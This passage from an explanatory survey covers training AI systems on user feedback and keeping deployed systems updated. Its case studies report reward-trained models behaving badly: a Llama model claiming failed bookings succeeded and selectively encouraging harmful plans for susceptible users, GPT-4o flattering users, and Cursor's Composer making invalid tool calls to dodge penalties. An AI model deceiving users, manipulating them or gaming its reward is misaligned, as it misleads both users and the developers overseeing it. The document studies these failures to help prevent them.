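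The flip formula helps explain why developers should assign trust to users. Someone who answers at random has an e of 0.5, so the developer loses nothing by ignoring their ratings. Someone who lies 90% of the time has a contrast of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Their ratings are harmful if the developer takes them at face value, but quite informative if the developer knows to reverse them. To estimate a user's e, the developer needs several ratings from that user and something to compare them with. If the developer compares them with other users' ratings, an expert who rejects a fluent mistranslation that everyone else approves will look like a troll. Having users rate a few outputs of known quality avoids this problem, but people who open a new account for every few ratings will escape either check.

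Another approach is to calculate the most damage an attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives guaranteed limits on this damage for systems that learn continuously from data, including when attackers adjust to what the system has learned. One of its tests uses ratings of how helpful responses are, but the reward model is a weighted sum of text features, much simpler than the reward models companies use to train chat systems.

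## When user approval departs from quality

Suppose a shopping site translates "battery not included" into Spanish as "batería incluida" ("battery included"). The phrase is fluent, so shoppers who read no English will consistently approve it. Their feedback is reliable but not valid, because it doesn't measure whether the translation is accurate.

Users can also reject a correct output. For example, a sales manager might ask a database whether sales rose after an advertising campaign. The correct query subtracts returned goods and shows a fall, while a faulty one ignores returns and shows a rise. Unlike the shopper, the manager could check the answer but has little wish to, and may well accept the rise and mark the fall as wrong.

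Invalid feedback does more harm as ratings accumulate. Take the shoppers who approve 70% of fluent but wrong titles and 60% of clumsy but accurate ones. If a developer collects ten ratings of one title of each kind and keeps the more popular, tossing a coin to settle ties, the wrong title wins about 68% of the time. With 100 ratings of each, it wins 93% of the time, and with 1,000 it wins practically always.

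Stronger training has a similar effect. In RLHF, developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model p₀. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp( r(x,y) / β )

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the manager the correct query 80% of the time and the flattering one 20% of the time, and that users' approval gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.7.

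| β | Probability of the flattering query |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 |

The rewards are the same in every row after the first. A small bias in the reward makes the system nearly always wrong if the developer optimises hard enough.

### Do people mark down unwelcome replies?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. An objective version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two others had to agree with users, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable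 one 8.7%. On ordinary test questions without this pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the uninstructed one. The agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users a good deal.

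Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so these ratings don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a correct one. The objective version may also have been rated lower for its tone rather than for disagreeing.

Other experiments also found that user approval can depart from quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable) responses 9% higher than others, although such responses impaired their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely than those who chose another system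 to feel that their chosen system understood them best, but no more likely to find its advice the most useful. Their approval measured something they valued, but a developer could easily mistake that for the quality of the advice.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may not be causal, since people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer.

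Users gave a heart to only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, oversampling those with hearts to make up 10% and labelling the rest 0. The model predicted well how users would react to new versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts across ten versions. But it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which seldom got hearts.

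They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness and safety models were trained on annotators' judgments. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. A penalty kept the policy close to the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

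| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised hearts by 28% and the smaller one by 9.7%. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may send many. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful but not longer.

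The models trained on hearts also began to end conversations. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one in the training data. The heavily weighted model learned to write farewells such as "bye, sending love!" whether or not the user wanted to leave. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Farewells and hearts appeared together in the log because both came at the end of pleasant conversations, and adding a farewell does not make a conversation pleasant.

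At Meta, the reward model's average score rose by 33% for the heavily weighted version, close to the 28% rise in real hearts. The model predicted users' reactions fairly well, but hearts were a poor measure of a useful reply. On eBay, by contrast, the reward model had overrated translations with serious faults.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

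The update changed several things, including memory and data freshness, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of user feedback than Meta's test, which varied only the weight on hearts.

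The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before the release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while a small group of ordinary users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If these ratings reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in the trial. The translation experiments that used BLEU as both the training reward and the test metric had the same weakness.

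On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. By August, according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had also changed how it uses feedback, though it gave no details.

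### Learning which users to mislead

Average ratings can hide a system that treats a few users badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can produce such a system. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. KTO learns from separate positive and negative ratings, so it doesn't need paired examples.

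In one task, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking. This resembles the mistranslated battery example, except that here training itself produced the false statement.

In another task, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The researchers described only 2% of them in ways that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had these users reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not reveal that a user was gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

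Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sensible advice. Sensible advice for everyone gets 98% approval, and encouragement for everyone gets 2%. A model that tells the groups apart and gives each the response it approves of gets 100%. The developer would see the rise from 98% to 100% as an improvement. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

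The ratings came from prompts that the researchers wrote, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. A classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

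Users who had already adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it wrote for them, gave much lower ones, often because they regretted it. The study didn't train a model on the ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. But it suggests that users give lower ratings when they can see that a reply has harmed them.

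### Limiting the influence of approval

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. In Han and colleagues' test, reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to about 4% and prevented the repeated goodbyes, though "bye" was still nearly three times as common as before. The reduction also eliminated about two thirds of the extra hearts. Developers have to find the right weight by experiment, and it may change when they change anything else, as OpenAI found when it combined updates that had each looked beneficial. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

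A developer who knows the direction of the bias can subtract it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, which amounts to a penalty on agreement:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ A(x,y)

Here A measures how far the reply agrees with the user, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the sales manager example, if A is 1 for the flattering query and 0 for the correct one, a λ of 0.1 makes their rewards equal. The flattering query then stays at 20%, however weak the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and one that doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones would also penalize the system for confirming a real rise in sales.

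OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two models differed in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole reduction.

Filtering the training data worked less well for Williams and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which is harder to detect. Mixing in safety training, even as three quarters of the data, also did little to reduce the harmful advice. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded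 that the problem was solved.

### Waiting for the outcome

The shopper who approved "batería incluida" will find out that the translation was wrong when the parcel arrives, so a rating given after delivery would count against it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of delayed feedback with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them, for instance whether a television had 8K resolution.

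The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated customers. For one version, the customers gave ratings straight after the conversation. For the other, a language model first simulated the purchase and its result, and the customers gave ratings afterwards. The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate, because the assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it can't improve the simulated result that way.

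Two hundred people then used the assistants and rated them before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the need and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
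|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two assistants about equally. A company comparing only these immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that misled far fewer customers. The other assistant's customers had an average utility below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

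The experiment favoured delayed feedback because a product either had the required feature or did not, and buyers learned this at once. Outside the experiment, results can take months and have many causes. The sales manager will eventually see the accounts, but may blame the market. Some people never find out. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on false beliefs went on believing them.

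Companies also track whether users come back, a delayed form of approval that they can measure without asking anyone. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying, but training on hearts still made the replies less helpful. OpenAI tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, reasoning that people come back to something useful, though they may also come back for flattery.

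### Expert checks and annotators' biases

Experts can sometimes see problems that users can't. A bilingual reader would quickly catch the mistranslated battery, and OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o while users were approving it. OpenAI later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on replies to people in distress, and reported that replies that didn't meet its standards became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI set those standards with the experts' help, so the figure measures how much better the model met them, rather than whether users fared better.

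Experts can read only a sample of conversations, so they can easily miss rare failures. If a system misleads 2% of users, a reviewer needs to read about 150 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it misleads one in 1,000, the reviewer needs to read about 3,000. Reviewers should therefore also read conversations in which they expect trouble, such as those with distressed users, and the system's responses to its own training prompts, where Williams and colleagues found the harmful behaviour that general tests missed.

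Paid annotators also like agreement and confident prose, so replacing users' ratings with theirs would not remove the problem. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when those responses are no more truthful. Williams and colleagues point to an experiment in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead annotators about factual and programming questions. Annotators also follow researchers' guidelines, which Han and colleagues argue may not reflect what users want.

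However, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages reveal who the user is, which made it possible to single out the susceptible 2%. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice, and used the reward model to pick the best. This did not much change how common replies that could mislead or disempower users were, whereas users' own ratings seemed to favour conversations with such replies.

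Annotators probably judge flattering responses more reliably than users do, but they have no advantage when the error isn't visible in the conversation. For example, neither group can tell from a chat that a flight booking failed. A developer with access to the airline's records can check, and can withhold the reward for any booking that doesn't exist.

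## Updating a deployed system as its data drift

A deployed system soon receives inputs that were not in its training data, because sellers list new products, shoppers pick up new slang and databases gain columns. The right output for an old input can also change, for example when a country elects a new government. Both are forms of drift. The system itself causes a third change, because people adjust their requests to what it does well. Developers can train on new feedback to keep up, but each update also changes the outputs that users judge next.

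### Telling the kinds of drift apart

If last year's correct outputs are still correct for the same inputs, only the inputs are drifting. This is what happens when a new slang word appears, because old sentences keep their old translations. When an old word takes on a new meaning, the correct output for the same input can change. The same is true of the question "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?", for which the answer was Bill English in early 2017 and Jacinda Ardern a year later.

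Semantic parsers avoid much of this second problem by looking answers up. The number of orders placed in 2023 may change as clerks enter late ones, but the query that counts them stays the same. But a question about "last year" needs a different query every January. Old training examples remain correct when only the inputs drift, but become wrong when the outputs drift.

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, observed users adapting to their system. In their game, a person and a software agent collect sets of matching cards in a shared 3D world, with the agent following instructions that the person types. Over eleven rounds, the share of instructions that specified several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, perhaps because users found that the agent often failed at them. The agent therefore got less feedback on the kind of instruction it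 most needed to practise.

### How much outdated systems lose

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse a language model performs when its training data are out of date. The researchers trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that also covered 2018 and 2019, then measured both models' perplexity on unseen documents from those two years. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

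| Text | Recent model | Outdated model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened as the test documents got further from 2017. The 16% figure partly reflects a tougher comparison, because more than a third of the recent model's training data in that collection came from the test years, compared with 6% in the smaller collection. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem.

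The outdated model was much worse at predicting words that had only recently become common, such as "Novichok", with a perplexity of 110. Its perplexity was 695 when such a word first appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first appearance was still in its context. A model can therefore use some new information from its context without further training.

Access to current text isn't always enough to keep a system accurate. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found that the answers to about 16.5% of the questions in a widely used collection depended on when or where someone asked. Even with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia to search, a question-answering system was about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since its training data than on those whose answers had not. Outdated training may not explain the whole gap, because questions with changing answers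 may also be harder for other reasons.

These systems are far weaker than current chat models, which can search the web and probably make better use of what they find. The newer experiments below measure how well systems learn from feedback over time, not how quickly they become outdated without it.

### What acceptance rates reveal

A fall in acceptance is the most obvious sign of drift. Suppose users accept 80% of a parser's queries. Someone then renames a column, which breaks a tenth of the queries users would have accepted, and acceptance falls to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, the developer needs about 440 verdicts from before the change and 440 from after it. If users give a verdict on one answer in a hundred, the parser has to answer 44,000 questions after the change to collect the second 440.

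Tracking acceptance by topic helps to detect narrower changes, which barely affect the average. If 1% of questions are about New Zealand's government and all the answers to them become wrong, overall acceptance falls by less than a percentage point, and the developer would need about 40,000 verdicts from before the change and as many from after it to detect the drop. Within that topic, acceptance falls from 80% to almost nothing, and ten verdicts are enough to detect that.

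User feedback reveals an outdated answer only if users notice the error. After an election changes the prime minister, users who missed the news will approve the old name, and some may reject the new one. If users share a mistake, the acceptance rate stays high however many of them respond.

The acceptance rate can also rise because users have given up on questions that the system answers badly. Suppose a tenth of the questions put to a shop's system are about new products, and users accept 20% of the answers to these and 80% of the rest. The overall acceptance rate is 74%. If people stop asking about new products, it rises to 80%, although the system hasn't improved. To find such gaps, the developer has to check which topics have disappeared from the log, or test the system on questions that users haven't asked recently.

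### Retraining in rounds

Suhr and Artzi's experiment shows how much a system can gain from repeated retraining. They started with an agent trained on 8,790 instructions that people had carried out for each other. Each round then had four steps:

1. Users play with the current agent and press a positive or negative button whenever they like.
2. A program subtracts 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time, and gives the action under way at that moment a reward of 1 or −1. Actions without feedback take the reward of a later action, if there is one within the next eight.
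3. The researchers train a new agent from scratch on the original examples and the feedback from all rounds so far.
4. They deploy the new agent.

Training used REINFORCE with the same capped ratio that Gao and colleagues used for question answering. The original examples counted as actions with a reward of 1, so they stayed in the mixture throughout.

Crowd workers judged the agent's performance on a sample of 800 instructions per round. Its accuracy by their judgments rose from 66.7% to 82.1% over 46,573 instructions, with most of the improvement in the first six rounds. The whole experiment cost about $16,000.

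Some of this gain came from the users. To measure how much, Suhr and Artzi redeployed the first agent alongside the last one and randomly assigned players to one of the two. The first agent now carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly, 3.7 points more than at the start, even though it had not been retrained, because players had learned to give it instructions it could follow. The last agent reached 83.6%, so about four fifths of the improvement came from the agent's training.

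In a shorter experiment, discarding the negative feedback slowed learning, and fourth-round accuracy was 76.8% without it compared with 81.0% with it. As in question answering, a weak start mainly harms the first users. An agent that started with only a quarter of the original examples improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but players gave positive ratings to only 2% of their first-round games with it.

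A system can learn this way without explicit feedback. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had the system write instructions for people to follow. They judged whether an instruction was clear by comparing what people did with what the instruction was meant to convey.

The rules of the game never changed, so old examples stayed correct. Retraining on all past data works less well when the right outputs change. Suppose the log holds 1,000 approved answers naming Bill English and 50 naming Jacinda Ardern. A model that reproduces these proportions will give the correct answer, Ardern, about 5% of the time.

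The developer could give older examples less weight. If the weight halves every month, 1,000 approvals from six months ago count as about 16, and the new name gets a probability of 76%. But this also heavily discounts old data on topics where nothing has changed. Removing only the outdated examples would be better, and the acceptance rate for each topic can help the developer find them.

### Choosing among several models

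Instead of retraining a model, a developer can keep several and use feedback to choose among them. Naradowsky and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among their eight translation systems. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the system with the best average rating and otherwise picks one at random. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) picks the system with the highest value of

average rating + √(2 ln N / n)

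where N is the number of ratings for all systems together and n is the number for this one. The second term favours systems with few ratings. If system A averages 0.6 over 400 ratings and system B averages 0.5 over 20, their values are 0.77 and 1.28, so the next user gets B. This made UCB slow to settle on the best system.

The third method, LinUCB, predicts each system's rating from features of the sentence, such as its length. When the researchers alternated between talks and patents every 100 sentences, LinUCB was making nearly ideal choices within the first 50 sentences. It can respond immediately to a change in input because it has already learned which system suits which kind of text.

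A change in the correct outputs is harder to handle, because the earlier ratings become misleading. Suppose a system has averaged 0.7 over 5,000 ratings and its real quality suddenly falls to 0.4. Its average will stay above that of a system rated 0.6 until it has received 2,500 more ratings. Averaging only recent ratings would shorten this delay but make each choice between systems noisier.

The chosen model can also keep learning. In *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering*, Ye, Xie and Ng (2023) started with five models, each trained on a different dataset, and adapted them to a sixth. For each batch of questions, two models answer, and a simulated user picks the better answer to each question or states no preference. Both models then train on the preferred answers. The method tends to choose pairs that have often beaten the others, but adds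 a term like UCB's to favor pairs it has rarely tried. At the end, it keeps only the best model.

With one type of language model, this method reached an F1 of 83.4 on SQuAD and 59.7 on NewsQA, compared with 80.1 and 55.1 for ordinary UCB. The benefit came from sharing the better answer, since the method did worse than UCB on both datasets when Ye and colleagues removed the joint training. The preferred answer may still be wrong. If the user wanted a full date, for example, "December 1879" could be better than "June 1878" but still incomplete. Corrupting half of the feedback made learning fail quickly. The target dataset stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested transfer to new text rather than adaptation to continuing change.

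### Retrieving stored feedback

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and add stored feedback to its prompt, as FD-NL2SQL and OpenAI's data agent do. If a stored answer becomes outdated, the developer can delete it, which is much easier than removing it from a model's parameters.

In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such stores help on new tasks. They combined 11 datasets in two languages, covering general, legal and academic subjects. A language model played the user and commented on answers to four fifths of the tasks. The researchers then tested each system on the rest, comparing three systems built to manage a model's memory with plain search over the stored conversations.

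None of the memory systems consistently did better than plain search. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did best with no memory. Performance also varied considerably as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks. Ai and colleagues suggest that the memory systems treat comments on past answers like any other facts, so they don't extract what those comments imply about how to do the next task.

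*Different Feedback, Different Updates* repeated the test with newer simulated feedback. Its results for the model Qwen3-8B are averages on a scale where higher is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 49.2 |
| Plain search over past conversations | 48.8–49.0 |
| Four memory systems | 43.0–47.5 |
| Supervised training on improved answers | 48.6 |
| Self-distillation from follow-up messages | 49.6 |
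| Updates chosen by type of feedback | 55.9 |

Here even plain search did no better than ignoring the feedback. The last method, which the paper proposes, separates requirements that every correct answer must meet from optional preferences. It trains the model to meet the requirements by default and uses a second component to decide when to apply the preferences.

These scores may overstate how well the systems would do in real services. In the same paper, an LLM judged feedback clear and specific enough to be fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of tasks from real conversations. The correct answers in MemoryBench also don't change over time, so the benchmark can't test the main advantage of a store, which is that developers can correct it quickly.

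### Learning every night

Most experiments stop after a few updates. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models for much longer, in one case for a simulated year. In most runs, the model made purchases in a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted and on recent examples from earlier nights. The score is the average reward, out of 100, on 50 held-out shopping tasks.

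| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

When the model judged its own work, it learned almost as quickly as it did from the true outcome, but then lost most of what it had gained. In the year-long runs where it was also given the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 on about the sixth day, so a one-week experiment would have looked successful. By the end of the year, the average had fallen to 5, below the 14 scored by models that never trained.

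Kongsilp also trained a separate model to score attempts from users' reactions, and kept it fixed so that the learner could not influence it. One version scored politeness as approval. It gave full marks to an attempt after a simulated shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" Three of five runs collapsed to a score between 0 and 3 after training on one to three of these mis-scored failures on the first night.

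A later version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Clear verdicts were rare, so these models learned from about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp could not explain the decline. Training a model on true outcomes but only two examples a day would show whether the shortage of examples was the cause.

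Interpreting users' reactions correctly doesn't help when the users can't see the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers sincerely thanked the model for bookings and changes it had not made, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted had failed. In 30 days, the larger of the two models went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%.

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only produce more failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of these collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one never learned anything.

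The results may not apply to larger models or more subtle skills. All the users were simulated, and in the shop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. The share of tasks in which they bought something rose from 19% before training to 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products they chose matched the requests no better than before.

### Forgetting and self-reinforcing error

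Training on new examples can overwrite old skills because both depend on the same parameters. In Naradowsky and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a general translation system on patents raised its BLEU on patents from 36.0 to 62.3 but lowered it on general text from 29.4 to 8.0. Even perfect feedback doesn't prevent this. When Kongsilp's larger customer-service model was trained only on conversations that had really succeeded, its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it wasn't trained on. About three quarters of its training examples were airline conversations. Mixing in old examples from every kind of task might limit this loss, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

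Repeated training can also amplify a small error in the feedback. Suppose each new version reproduces the outputs that users accepted from the last one. The odds of a correct output then change in each round as follows:

new odds = old odds × (acceptance of correct outputs / acceptance of wrong outputs)

When users can recognise errors, this helps. If they accept 94% of correct outputs and 6% of wrong ones, a single round multiplies the odds by about 16. But recall the shoppers who approve 60% of accurate but clumsy titles and 70% of fluent but wrong ones. The odds shrink by a seventh in each round, with these results for a system that starts out 80% accurate:

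| Rounds | Accurate titles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 15% |

A test of a single update could easily miss the first drop. Meanwhile, the users' acceptance rate would rise from 62% to about 68%, so anyone watching only that rate would see steady improvement.

### Updating a code editor several times a day

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models far more often than once a night. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers press a key to accept a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

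0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

REINFORCE needs feedback on the current model's own outputs, so Cursor releases each new version to users before making the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the code was correct.

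*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. It takes about five hours to collect user interactions, convert them into rewards, update the model and test it before release. In live comparisons, edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the programmer's code, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction were 3.1% less common.

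The model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

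Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they have work to finish. This holds for failures users can see, but users can also approve of flattery or miss a hidden fault. Both problems at Cursor came from how the company converted user behaviour into rewards, and more user data would have reinforced them.

### Held-out tests and rollback

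A developer can catch many of these failures by testing each new version on tasks that never enter the training data. A fixed set of older tasks shows whether the system has forgotten anything. But if the correct answers change, this set becomes outdated, and a model that correctly names the new prime minister will lose points. The developer also needs recent tasks with independently checked answers, including some on topics that users have stopped asking about.

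Cursor runs such tests before every release. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its code suggestions. It tests each new model offline, then has its staff use it, and finally compares it with the existing model in a randomised trial with users.

Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a slow decline. A system updated every five hours goes through about 34 versions a week. If each version loses 0.3 points, too little for most tests to detect, the system will be about 10 points worse after a week. Comparing each candidate with an older version as well would reveal this decline.

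If a version fails, the developer can return to an earlier one. In Kongsilp's year-long runs, keeping the version with the best test score would have preserved an average score of about 52 instead of 5. Comparing versions this way requires held-out tasks with known outcomes, but far fewer than training on known outcomes would.

Restoring an earlier model isn't enough if the faulty feedback stays in the log, because the next update will train on it again. In one of Kongsilp's runs, the judge accepted a single polite failure on the first night, and the model kept training on bad examples and scored zero for the remaining 60 days. Before training resumes, the developer has to remove or relabel those examples and fix the judge that accepted them. A rollback also loses what the newer version correctly learned about the changed world, so the developer has to keep the sound feedback and retrain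 on it.
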